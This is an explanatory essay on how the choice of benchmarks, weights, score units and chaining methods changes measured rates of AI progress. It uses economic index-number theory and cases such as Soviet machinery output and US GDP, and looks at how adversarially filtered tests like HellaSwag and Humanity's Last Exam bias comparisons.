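# How the choice of yardstick changes measured rates of AI progress

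## What has to be decided before anyone can say how fast AI is improving?

A rate of AI progress is a measure of how quickly AI models become more able, such as points gained per year on an index or the number of months it takes a measure to double. Nobody can observe a model's ability directly, so researchers infer it from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GSM8K, for example, is a collection of school arithmetic word problems. OTIS Mock AIME imitates an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, and FrontierMath contains much harder problems, some of them close to research. A model's score on each of these benchmarks is the share of problems for which its final answer is correct.

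The score also depends on how the tester runs the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, gets 36% on OTIS Mock AIME when it answers straight away and 78% when it is allowed to reason at length first.

### Why no single test covers the whole history

Scores near full marks (the ceiling) or near zero (the floor) do little to separate better models from worse ones. A benchmark at its ceiling is saturated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. In its mathematics results, OpenAI's March 2023 GPT-4 gets 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gets 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath. GSM8K therefore had little room left to measure progress after GPT-4, and OTIS Mock AIME has little room left to measure progress after GPT-5.

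A benchmark can hide real differences between models that score near the bottom of its scale. GPT-4 and Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, both score 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, yet they are more than six points apart on Epoch AI's broader index of ability. Six points was about a year's progress for the best models of that period.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they took the gap between the best model and the fifth best and divided it by the statistical error expected for a test of that size. A small result means the leading models are too close to tell apart. On this measure, 29 of the benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. The rate was already 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old, against 54.5% among those older than five years, and the trend with age was too weak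 to rule out chance. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, though only four benchmarks did this. Because the method treats the best model's score so far as the ceiling, a benchmark can also count as saturated when all the leading models do equally badly and still have plenty of room to improve.

Benchmark writers respond with harder tests, and they often choose questions because current models fail them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) cite HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The best models of the day score low on such a test at first, and older models score close to zero. Kwa and colleagues, most of whom worked at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that single benchmarks cannot support a meaningful comparison between models as far apart as GPT-2 (2019) and o1 (2024).

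A rate of AI progress that covers more than a few years needs several tests, and somebody has to decide how to combine them. Economists face a similar difficulty when they measure prices over decades in which the goods change, and they call it the index-number problem. For AI, there are three decisions to make: which tasks to include and how much weight to give each, what unit to convert scores into, and how to join results from different tests.

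Anyone measuring the rate of progress also has to decide which models' scores to plot. Most published rates follow frontier models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) counts a model as frontier if it scored strictly higher on release than every model before it. This choice matters because more frequent releases can make progress look faster. Epoch AI repeated its analysis with three other ways of preparing the data, and its main conclusions held.

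### Which tasks count, and how much

An index's basket is the set of tasks it covers, and a task's weight is how much it counts. A plain percentage gives every question the same weight, so an author who writes fifty algebra problems and ten geometry problems makes algebra count five times as much as geometry, perhaps without noticing. Kwa and colleagues choose their weights openly, reducing the weight of tasks that belong to large families of similar tasks.

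The choice of test can change how fast AI appears to improve. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. At their "high" reasoning settings, they score 77%, 84% and 91% on OTIS Mock AIME, a gain of seven points each time. On FrontierMath they score 11%, 10% and 27%, so all of the progress comes between o3 and GPT-5. Both tests consist of mathematics problems with checkable answers, and the results would presumably vary more if tests of law, nursing or plumbing were included.

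Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI progress. Three of them, which focus heavily on programming and mathematics, sped up around the time companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, an index built on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers may not have trained for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a change of pace.

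METR mainly measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete, and it has found that this trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Nearly all of those tasks come from software and research. Because AI abilities differ so much between types of task, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs.

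### What unit a score becomes

The OTIS Mock AIME scores of 77%, 84% and 91% show steady progress in percentage points, with a gain of seven at each step. Measured by failures, the first step removes 30% of them and the second removes 44%. Statisticians often prefer log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In that unit, the first gain is 0.45 and the second is 0.66. The same three scores can therefore show a constant pace or an accelerating one, and further testing would not settle which description is right.

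Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about the size or speed of progress need an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI ability. Systems can be ranked without one, since 91% beats 84% in any sensible unit, but measuring a rate of progress requires one because it involves comparing the sizes of different gains.

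### How results on different tests are to be joined

Suppose someone wants to draw a single trend line from the models of early 2023 to GPT-5. GSM8K separates the early models well. LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, scores 11%, the larger LLaMA-65B scores 54%, and GPT-4 scores 92%. OTIS Mock AIME separates the later models. Connecting the two tests requires knowing what gain on OTIS Mock AIME corresponds to a given gain on GSM8K, and the direct evidence for that comes from models tested on both.

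Epoch AI's published scores for these tests include only five such models, which score between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. These scores are near the top of one test and the bottom of the other, where scores are least informative, so a link between these two tests alone would depend on a few percentage points. An index built from dozens of benchmarks has many more overlaps, but it still has to estimate each link. An error in one link moves the models on either side of it closer together or further apart, which changes the measured rate of progress.

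Testers can rely less on overlaps by running old models on new tasks, if the old models are still available and do not all score zero. They can also look for a property that every task shares, such as the time a person needs to do it.

### Four kinds of measure

The simplest measure is a fixed test, with the same tasks and scoring for every model in the period. It doesn't require linking scores from different tests, and anyone can see what it contains. It is useful only for as long as models take to go from the lowest scores to the highest.

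The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fits a single measure of ability to models' scores on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models tested on more than one of them. The size of a point is arbitrary, because the scale is set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and other models are scored relative to those two.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, based on its successes and failures on tasks of known length. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes tasks several times faster than a person would.

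The last kind of measure is the price of a given level of ability. The analyst picks a level, such as a particular score on a benchmark, and records the lowest price at which any model on sale reaches it. Progress is a fall in that price, so the best models matter less than the cheapest ones that reach the chosen level.

### The same models on two scales

ECI and time horizons cover largely the same models, but their curves have different shapes. From September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, to June 2026, the top ECI score rose in roughly a straight line. Epoch AI estimates the slope at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

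Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which multiplies them by 3.3 in a year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a factor of ten in a year, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Three models with figures on both scales, released a little under six months apart, make the contrast concrete.

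| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | about 12 hours |

ECI rises 8.2 points in the first step and 5.0 in the second, which looks like a slowdown. Over the same two steps, the time horizon grows 2.7-fold and then more than fivefold, which looks like an acceleration.

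Three models are a small sample, and Claude Opus 4.6 was not the top model on ECI when Anthropic released it. The 12-hour figure is also very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, and at the low end of that range the second step would be slightly smaller than the first. METR had also moved to a larger set of tasks in between, and by May 2026 that set was itself close to its ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Still, the difference in shape does not depend on these three models. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of time horizons before comparing them with ECI, and the two curves are both roughly straight only after that conversion.

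### Who uses the rates

Forecasters extend METR's time-horizon trend into the future. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In January 2026 Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, used the trend to predict the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run doubling time implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra guessed 24 because recent growth might have been faster. By early March, Cotra considered 24 hours much too low.

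Many developers of frontier models have committed to choosing safeguards according to what their models can do, as Kwa and colleagues note, and risk assessments now also consider the speed of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Its main estimate is the 1.9-fold acceleration reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. The estimate rests on Anthropic's own index of ability, so "1.9-fold" is only as meaningful as the points on that index. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

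Statistical agencies face this question when they compile price indexes. If a company charges the same monthly fee for a much better model, the customer gets more for the money. The agency has to decide how large a price cut that amounts to, which requires some measure of how much the model has improved.

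## What is the index-number problem?

The index-number problem is the difficulty of describing changes in many different quantities with a single figure. If a factory makes 10% more of everything it sells, its output has grown by 10%. If it makes twice as many tractors and the same number of ploughs, its growth depends on how many ploughs a tractor is worth. If that ratio changes between the first year and the last, more than one growth figure is defensible.

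Economists have worked on the problem since the nineteenth century, mainly to measure national output and the cost of living. For AI, tasks correspond to goods and scores to quantities.

### Two answers from the same hunt

Fenoaltea's *Of economics and statistics* (2019) gives the example of hunters who catch 100 beavers and 200 deer in the first year. Beavers sell for $2 each and deer for $1. The hunters then learn to imitate the beaver's mating call, which halves the time it takes to catch one. They now catch 200 beavers, the price of a beaver drops to $1, and the catch and price of deer stay the same.

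At the early prices, the catch rises in value from $400 to $600, so output grows by half. At the late prices, it rises from $300 to $400, so output grows by a third. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the extra beavers count for more when a beaver is worth two deer than when it is worth one. No further fact about hunting would determine which exchange rate to use.

### The formulas

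A change in the total value of output mixes changes in price with changes in quantity. Economists try to separate them into a price index and a quantity index, as Diewert explains in *Basic Index Number Theory* (2002). Étienne Laspeyres in 1871 and Hermann Paasche in 1874 proposed two natural formulas for the price index, both using quantities as weights. To measure output, economists use prices as the weights instead.

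In the table, q₀ and q₁ are the quantities of a good in the first and second periods, p₀ and p₁ are its prices, and Σ is the sum over all goods. The good's shares of total spending in the two periods are s₀ and s₁, so s₀ is p₀q₀ ÷ Σp₀q₀. The function ln is the natural logarithm, and exp is its inverse.

| Quantity index | Formula | Growth of the hunters' catch |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres (L) | Σp₀q₁ ÷ Σp₀q₀ | 1.50-fold |
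| Paasche (P) | Σp₁q₁ ÷ Σp₁q₀ | 1.33-fold |
| Fisher (F) | √(L × P) | 1.41-fold |
| Törnqvist (T) | exp[Σ ½(s₀ + s₁) × ln(q₁/q₀)] | 1.41-fold |

The Laspeyres index values both periods' goods at the earlier period's prices, and the Paasche index values them at the later period's prices. Irving Fisher's index is the geometric mean of the two. The Törnqvist index is a weighted average of each good's logarithmic growth, with the good's average spending share as its weight. It is usually very close to Fisher's index, according to *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan, 2000), a Federal Reserve Board paper on the American national accounts.

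All four compare two periods. A chained index covers a longer stretch by multiplying such comparisons together:

C = I(0,1) × I(1,2) × I(2,3) × …

Here I(0,1) is the growth from period 0 to period 1, calculated with any of the four formulas, I(1,2) is the growth over the next period, and so on. Each link uses prices from its own two periods, so the weights change as the economy does.

One way to choose among formulas is to list the properties a good index ought to have and see which formula has the most of them. Diewert (2003) concluded that Fisher's seems to do best. One property is that the price index times the quantity index should equal the change in total value. The hunters' catch was worth $400 in both years at that year's prices, so the two indexes should multiply to 1. Fisher's formula meets this test, with a quantity index of 1.41 and a price index of 0.71. The Törnqvist formula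 does not guarantee this.

That makes Fisher's index a sensible compromise, and official statisticians have reason to like it. But it only averages one answer that depends on early prices with another that depends on late prices, so it still can't be used to find what a beaver is really worth in deer.

### When early and late weights disagree

In 1923 the statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz found that the gap between the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes depends on whether the goods whose quantities grow fastest are also the ones whose prices rise fastest. Stuvel (1989), in *Von Bortkiewicz Formulae*, counts this result among the most remarkable in index-number theory.

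The derivation takes only a few steps. Write x for a good's quantity ratio, q₁/q₀, and y for its price ratio, p₁/p₀. The Laspeyres index is then Σs₀x, the average quantity ratio when each good counts according to its early spending share. The Paasche index is Σs₀xy ÷ Σs₀y. Subtracting the first from the second gives

P − L = cov(x, y) ÷ Σs₀y

where cov(x, y) is the covariance of the two ratios, Σs₀xy − (Σs₀x)(Σs₀y). It is positive when quantities and prices tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The divisor is the average price ratio, which is always positive, so the covariance alone decides which index is larger.

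For the hunters, the average quantity ratio is 1.5, the average price ratio is 0.75, and the average of their products is 1. The covariance of the two ratios is therefore 1 − 1.125, or −0.125. Dividing this by 0.75 gives −0.17, which equals 1.33 − 1.50.

The two indexes agree if every quantity grows at the same rate or every price does. They differ most when price and quantity growth vary widely across goods and are strongly correlated. A long period of technical change tends to produce this pattern, because the goods that become cheap to make are often the ones people buy many more of.

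Prices and quantities can also rise together. Landefeld and Parker, in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, give the example of the American expansion that included the Korean War build-up. Government spending grew rapidly, and government output later became expensive relative to other goods. Using the later prices gave government more weight and made growth over the whole expansion look faster.

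The derivation holds for any weights, not only prices. *Covariances and relationships between price indices* (von der Lippe, 2012) generalises the theorem and uses it to relate other pairs of indexes. The late-weighted index shows more growth if weight has moved towards whatever grew fastest, and less if weight has moved away from it. Benchmark writers move weight towards the fastest growth when they replace a saturated test with one where scores are still climbing, which is the opposite of the shift in the beaver example.

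### Soviet machinery

Measured growth is usually faster at early prices than at late ones. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, after the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. The Soviet government valued its industrial output at prices that were supposed to be those of 1926/27, before the country industrialised. *A dollar index of Soviet machinery output, 1927-28 to 1937* (Gerschenkron, 1951) valued Soviet machines in American dollars instead.

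Official figures showed Soviet machinery output growing 11-fold between 1927/28 and 1937. Gerschenkron's index, which used 1939 American prices, showed it growing 5.25-fold, according to figures that Harrison (2000) collected in *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955*. Fishlow (2003), in *Review of Gerschenkron 1962*, credits Gerschenkron with showing that inappropriate technique, rather than false statistics, had made Soviet growth look so rapid.

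However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect. The official series included military machinery, unlike Gerschenkron's. Soviet factories had also introduced many products after 1926/27, so the official index had to use invented base-year prices for them.

Later estimates by Richard Moorsteen isolate the effect better because they apply different prices to the same civilian machinery. Between 1928 and 1937, output grew 17.9-fold at 1928 prices, 8.9-fold at 1937 prices and 5.5-fold at 1955 prices. The annual growth rate was therefore about 38% at 1928 prices but about 21% at 1955 prices. Tractors and motor vehicles account for much of the difference between the results at 1928 and 1937 prices. Their share of machinery production rose from 1% to 37% over those years, while their prices fell by more than half.

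The choice of price year affects measured Soviet machinery output far more than ordinary mistakes do. Hodgman (1953), in *Soviet Machinery Output*, found an apparent arithmetical error in a second version of Gerschenkron's index, which measured value added rather than total output. Correcting it raised the 1937 figure by about 10%, from 445 to 488 (1927/28 = 100), whereas Moorsteen's highest estimate is more than three times his lowest.

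Applying Fisher's formula to Moorsteen's figures for the 1928 and 1937 price sets gives 12.6-fold growth, compared with about 10-fold in the official index after a correction for small workshops missing from its starting year. Harrison concludes that official statistics probably did not overstate machinery growth in the 1930s and may have understated it, although they did overstate the growth of industry as a whole. Harrison also rejects the presumption, common among historians, that the lowest estimate of Soviet growth is the most trustworthy.

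### An objection to the whole exercise

Fenoaltea thinks the Gerschenkron effect comes from measuring the wrong thing. In the hunters' example, the general price level and the total value of the catch stay the same. If "real output" means what the catch will buy in other goods, the two industries have not grown, and the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes both overstate their growth. In a variation where productivity doubles across the whole economy, both indexes understate growth.

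Between 1871 and 1911, production of new machines in Italy's engineering industry grew 10.4-fold, while maintenance, which workers still did by hand, grew 1.6-fold. New machines made up 45% of the industry in 1871 if measured at 1871 prices, but only 18.5% if measured at 1911 prices. The industry's measured growth is therefore 5.56-fold at 1871 prices and 3.23-fold at 1911 prices. Fenoaltea argues that neither figure is the industry's real growth, because a machine that has become easy to make is no longer the same thing economically.

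This is a good reason to be careful about the word "real", but it concerns the economic size of an industry rather than how many beavers the hunters can catch. Claims about AI ability are more like claims about the catch, because a model that translates well does not become less able when translation becomes cheap. Fenoaltea also accepts that, as wages rise, output converted into goods will grow at a different rate from output converted into labour, and calls the choice between the two measures arbitrary.

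### American growth in the 1990s

Until 1996, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculated real gross domestic product (GDP) by valuing every year's output at the prices of a single base year. Whelan recalculates growth for 1998 using different base years and gets 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices.

Computers are the main reason. Their prices had fallen so far that the computing power Americans bought in 1998 would have cost a vast sum in 1970. In the 1980s, BEA had adopted a hedonic index for computers, which estimates price changes at constant quality, and this made the measured fall in price much larger. A small number of goods then came to dominate economy-wide growth.

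Measured growth also depends on how finely statisticians divide up the economy. Whelan's method gives 5.5% growth for 1998 at 1992 prices, while BEA's unpublished estimate at the same prices, which split output into more categories, was 6.6%. Grouping goods together hides some of the difference between fast-growing and slow-growing ones, which makes the choice of base year seem to matter less.

Fixed prices can also make measured growth accelerate when production of each good is growing at a constant rate. *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002), an Economic Letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gives the example of a country that produces 10% more computers every year and a constant number of oranges. If computers and oranges each start as half of output by value, output at first-year prices grows by 5% in the first year. After twenty years, computers make up 87% of output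 at those prices, so output grows by 8.7% the next year, even though computer production is still growing at 10% and orange production at zero. If computers become cheaper in step with productivity, they remain half of spending at current prices, and an index that updates its weights shows growth of about 5% every year.

BEA used to deal with old prices by moving the base year forward every five years. This lowered growth figures for recent years, but it also made the figures for earlier decades less accurate. Landefeld and Parker call the result a "rewriting of economic history". According to Whelan, the five-year schedule would have produced predictable revisions of more than two percentage points to late-1990s growth.

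In 1996 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis switched to a chained Fisher index for real GDP, which compares each year with the one before, using prices from both years, and multiplies the results together. The growth rate for 1998 therefore no longer depends on whether the published series starts from 1990 or 1970.

One disadvantage of a chained index is that its parts do not add up to the whole. From 1996 to 1998, American GDP grew by 3.8% a year. An analyst who subtracted the published computer series from the published GDP series would conclude that everything else grew by only 2.1% a year. Whelan gives this as an example of a serious mistake, because the subtraction values computers at 1992 prices, while the GDP total gives them the much smaller weight they had by 1996. To measure growth in everything else, the analyst has to build a new chained index without computers. Similarly, subtracting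 the points earned in mathematics from a chained index of AI ability would not show how quickly the other abilities improved.

### How a chained index drifts

Chaining makes an index depend on the path that prices and quantities take, instead of on one base year. After the second year, the hunters are catching 200 beavers at $1 each and 200 deer at $1 each. In the third year they forget the mating call, so the beaver catch falls back to 100 and the beaver price returns to $2, while deer stay the same. Every quantity and price is now the same as at the start.

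A chained Laspeyres index does not return to its starting level. The first link compares $600 with $400 and gives 1.5. The second link values the catch at second-year prices, when a beaver cost $1, so it compares $300 with $400 and gives 0.75. The product of the two links is 1.125, so the index shows growth of 12.5% even though the hunters catch no more animals than they did at the start.

This is called chain drift, and it happens because the index counts the extra 100 beavers at $2 each when the hunters learn the call but at only $1 each when they forget it. If the hunters learned and forgot the call ten times, the index would end at more than three times its starting level.

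Fisher's formula avoids the drift in this case because its first link, 1.41, and its second, 0.71, multiply to 1. But it can still drift when the route passes through three or more different sets of prices and quantities. Fisher's index does not generally pass what economists call the circularity test, which requires every route between two periods to give the same answer.

Measured growth can depend heavily on whether two years are compared directly or through a year in between. Using Moorsteen's data on Soviet machinery, Harrison calculated that output grew 33-fold between 1928 and 1955 if Fisher's formula compares the two years directly, and 43-fold if it links 1928 to 1937 and 1937 to 1955. Harrison thinks the second, chained figure may be preferable because it also uses 1937 prices, but there is no separate measurement of "true" growth to check it against.

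### Three models and two tests

The same arithmetic applies to AI scores. Suppose three models, released one after another, take an old test and a new one.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2% |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | 90% | 60% |

How much better model C measures than model A depends on the test, on the chain of comparisons linking the two models, and on whether gains are defined as ratios of scores or differences in log-odds.

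| Measure of the gain from A to C | Ratio of scores | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Old test throughout | 1.5-fold | 1.79 |
| New test throughout | 30-fold | 4.30 |
| A to B on the old test, B to C on the new | 4-fold | 2.77 |
| A to B on the new test, B to C on the old | 11.25-fold | 3.32 |

The third row is the normal chained index, which uses each test in its own period. It leaves out the new test's tenfold gain from A to B, perhaps with good reason. If the new test has 50 questions, A's score of 2% is one correct answer, and one more lucky guess would cut the 30-fold gain to 15-fold. Few people would choose the reversed test order in the last row, but it shows that the measured gain depends on which test covers which period, even when the models and scores stay the same.

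Averaging the results for the two tests doesn't remove the problem, because the answer depends on the kind of average. The ordinary arithmetic mean of 1.5 and 30 is 15.75, the geometric mean is 6.7 and the harmonic mean is 2.9. (The harmonic mean averages the reciprocals of the ratios and then takes the reciprocal of the result.) Averaging each model's scores before taking the ratio gives 31% for A and 75% for C, a 2.4-fold gain.

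Each method weights the tests, even when it seems to treat them equally. The arithmetic mean of the ratios is equivalent to rescaling both tests so that A scores 1 on each, then adding the results. A percentage point on the new test then counts 30 times as much as one on the old test, because A scored 2% on the new test and 60% on the old. The harmonic mean is equivalent to making C score 1 on each test, so a point on the new test counts only one and a half times as much as a point on the old.

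The arithmetic mean is therefore a Laspeyres index, weighted by the first model's scores, and the harmonic mean is a Paasche index, weighted by the last model's. Scores grew fastest on the new test while its relative weight fell from 30 to 1.5, so the Paasche figure is much lower, as Bortkiewicz's result requires. Fisher's formula takes the geometric mean of the two figures, 15.75 and 2.9, which is 6.7.

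Log-odds avoid part of this dispute. The average gain on the two tests is 3.04 whichever model serves as the reference, because differences do not need one. That average still depends on the decision to weight the two tests equally. The chained gain is 2.77 rather than 3.04, so the result also depends on the route, even in log-odds.

### Where AI differs from an economy

An economist can defend a set of weights by pointing to what people pay. If hunters and their customers trade one beaver for two deer, the price gives some evidence about cost and what buyers want. Benchmark questions aren't bought and sold, so when an author gives a school arithmetic problem and a research-level problem one point each, there are no market prices to check whether those weights are reasonable.

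The range of possible answers is wider for AI tests than for an economy. The Laspeyres and Paasche indexes use two sets of prices that people actually faced. The AI tests have no observed prices to rule out most of the range, so an author can weight the two tests to get any ratio between 1.5 and 30 for the three models.

The closest substitute for a price may be what a skilled person would charge to do the task. That could help, but it would introduce the Gerschenkron effect. The fee for translating a contract, for example, could be taken from before or after AI could do it. An index that used the earlier fees would give heavy weight to the tasks AI had since made cheap.

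Test scores also have an upper limit, which quantities of goods usually do not. Soviet machinery output could grow 18-fold, but a model that starts at 60% can improve its score by at most two-thirds, while one that starts at 2% can improve it up to 50-fold. The measured gain therefore depends heavily on the first model's score. If we count failures instead of successes, the old test shows the larger improvement. From A to C, failures fall from 40% to 10% on the old test, a fourfold reduction, and from 98% to 40% on the new test, a reduction of about two and a half times.

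The two fields are most alike in having to measure things that did not exist before, which economists call the new-goods problem. Soviet officials faced it constantly because they required a 1926/27 price for every product. In 1934 they approved more than 39,000 such prices, about 17,000 of them for machinery, even though many of the products had not existed in 1926/27. Harrison quotes the economist Warren Nutter, who compared measuring Soviet growth with asking "how much a caterpillar grows when it turns into a butterfly".

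In the early years, Soviet officials usually gave a new product the price it had when production began. That price was high because production runs were small, and officials kept it in the index after mass production had lowered the cost. This tended to give new products too much weight. According to Harrison, Western statisticians more often make the opposite mistake. They add new products late and treat them as near substitutes for old ones, so they miss part of the improvement.

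In 1940, the economist John Hicks proposed that the right base-year price for a good that did not yet exist is its choke price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. This defines the missing price, but nobody can observe a choke price directly.

A task that no earlier model could do leaves a similar gap. The missing information is how far the earlier models were from succeeding, rather than the task's weight, which the test's author can choose. A model could score 0% because it made one mistake at the last step or because it could not even start. Neither the ratio of a later score to zero nor the gain in log-odds has a finite value.

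Moorsteen handled new machines by looking for old ones that did the same job. When the International tractor replaced the Fordson-Putilovets, Moorsteen counted one International as two Fordsons because it was twice as heavy and twice as powerful. For AI tasks, the time a person needs could serve the same purpose as weight and power, but it would be hard to argue that an eight-hour programming project is worth exactly eight one-hour ones.

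## Can a test written after a model was built misjudge it?

A benchmark written after a model was built can misjudge that model, usually by making it look worse than it was. Progress since then looks faster as a result. The error comes from circumstances that often accompany a later benchmark, not from the date itself. For example, its authors may have already seen which questions current models fail, or the older model may not have been trained on the format.

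Kwa and colleagues avoided most of this problem when they wrote a test for older models. They needed tasks easy enough for models from before 2023, so they added 66 software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the model must pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. They wrote all the tasks before seeing any model attempt them and developed the prompt on a separate set of tasks, so the models' failures could not influence the selection.

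### Questions chosen because models fail them

Many benchmark authors keep a question only if current models get it wrong. Suppose an author tries 1,000 questions on model A, the best model at the time, and it answers 600 correctly. A later model, B, also answers 600 correctly, though not all the same ones.

| Who answers correctly | Questions | Does the author keep them? |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 450 | No |
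| Only A | 150 | No |
| Only B | 150 | Yes |
| Neither | 250 | Yes |

Models A and B score the same on the full collection. On the 400 questions that the author keeps, A scores 0% and B scores 37.5%. The gap appears because the test includes the 150 questions that only B answers correctly and leaves out the 150 that only A answers correctly.

The example assumes that A fails the same questions every time. If A instead had an even chance on every question at every attempt, the filter would not bias the result, because A would get about half of the remaining questions right on a second try. Real models' failures are partly consistent and partly random, so the size of the bias depends on how consistent they are.

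The filter also affects when progress seems to happen. It holds A's score close to zero, so the test can show little of the progress that led up to A. Later models' scores aren't held down in this way, so a trend line through the scores will tend to bend upwards around the date when the author chose the questions, even if ability grew at a steady pace.

### How HellaSwag's authors filtered it

HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of common sense that gives the start of a video caption or a how-to article and asks which of four endings comes next. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built it by filtering the wrong answers rather than whole questions. They had GPT, a 2018 forerunner of GPT-4, write many false endings. They then trained BERT-Large, the best model available for this kind of task, to tell true endings from false ones, and replaced the false endings it identified easily. They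 repeated this with new random splits of the data until BERT-Large's accuracy stopped falling. Finally, human workers looked for false endings that sounded realistic, and the team replaced those as well.

People scored 95.6% on HellaSwag and BERT-Large scored 47.3%, while guessing would give 25%. BERT-Large was still the best of the models tested, even though the test's false endings had been selected to fool it. Those endings fooled weaker models even more. The older ESIM+ELMo scored 33.3% on HellaSwag, down from 59% on the test's predecessor, SWAG.

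SWAG also had a filter, but a weaker one. *SWAG* (2018) describes a combination of four small models that used features of style such as sentence length and word choice. Filtering lowered their combined accuracy from 60% to nearly chance. BERT soon reached 86.7% on the same test.

BERT therefore scores 28 percentage points higher than ESIM+ELMo on SWAG and 14 points higher on HellaSwag. HellaSwag, which was filtered against BERT, shows half as much progress. The two tests also differ in other ways, including the length of the passages, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. But a smaller gain on HellaSwag is what we would expect from the example of models A and B.

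### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects, mostly at graduate level. Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it contained no image. They could submit a question with an exact answer only if every model failed it. They could submit a multiple-choice question even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

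On the finished exam, the four main filter models scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). Phan and colleagues say the low scores are "partially by design" and attribute the remaining correct answers to randomness in the models' output.

Most models that weren't used to filter the questions did hardly any better. Grok 2 scored 3.0%, close to GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% on the questions without images, where o1 scored 7.8%. The exception was o3-mini at its "high" setting, which scored 13.4% on those questions. One possible reason for the low scores is that the questions are very hard. Another is that models from the same period fail many of the same questions, so removing the questions that a few models could answer lowers the scores of others too. The published scores can't separate these explanations, but running old and new models on a random sample of the rejected questions would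 help.

This kind of filter also tends to keep faulty questions, because a model will rarely match a wrong answer key. If 2% of the 70,000 attempts involved a wrong key and the models failed all of them, those 1,400 questions would make up almost 11% of the 13,000 that passed the filter. Human reviewers could catch some, but they did not have to check a solution in full if it would take more than five minutes. After several audits, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. Disagreement does not always mean that the answer is wrong, but when it is, even an excellent model loses the mark, so the exam will understate progress near the top of its scale.

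### Tests follow what companies are training for

Benchmark authors want to tell the leading models apart, so they have a reason to write tests in subjects where those models are improving. They also prefer answers that a computer can check, and Humanity's Last Exam bans open-ended questions for this reason. Companies want checkable answers too, because they can train a reasoning model by letting it try many solutions and rewarding the correct ones. So benchmark authors and companies favour the same kinds of problem. Kwa and colleagues mention a similar influence on their own longer tasks, most of which need no vision because current models are relatively better with text.

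Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, and the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors published in *Nature*. The scores below come from the earlier version of the paper and cover only questions without images. The last row is an unweighted average of the exam's eight subject groups.

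| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.3% | 9.1% | 18.6% |
| Humanities | 2.6% | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| All questions without images | 2.3% | 8.5% | 13.4% |
| Eight subject groups, equally weighted | 2.3% | 8.5% | 10.0% |

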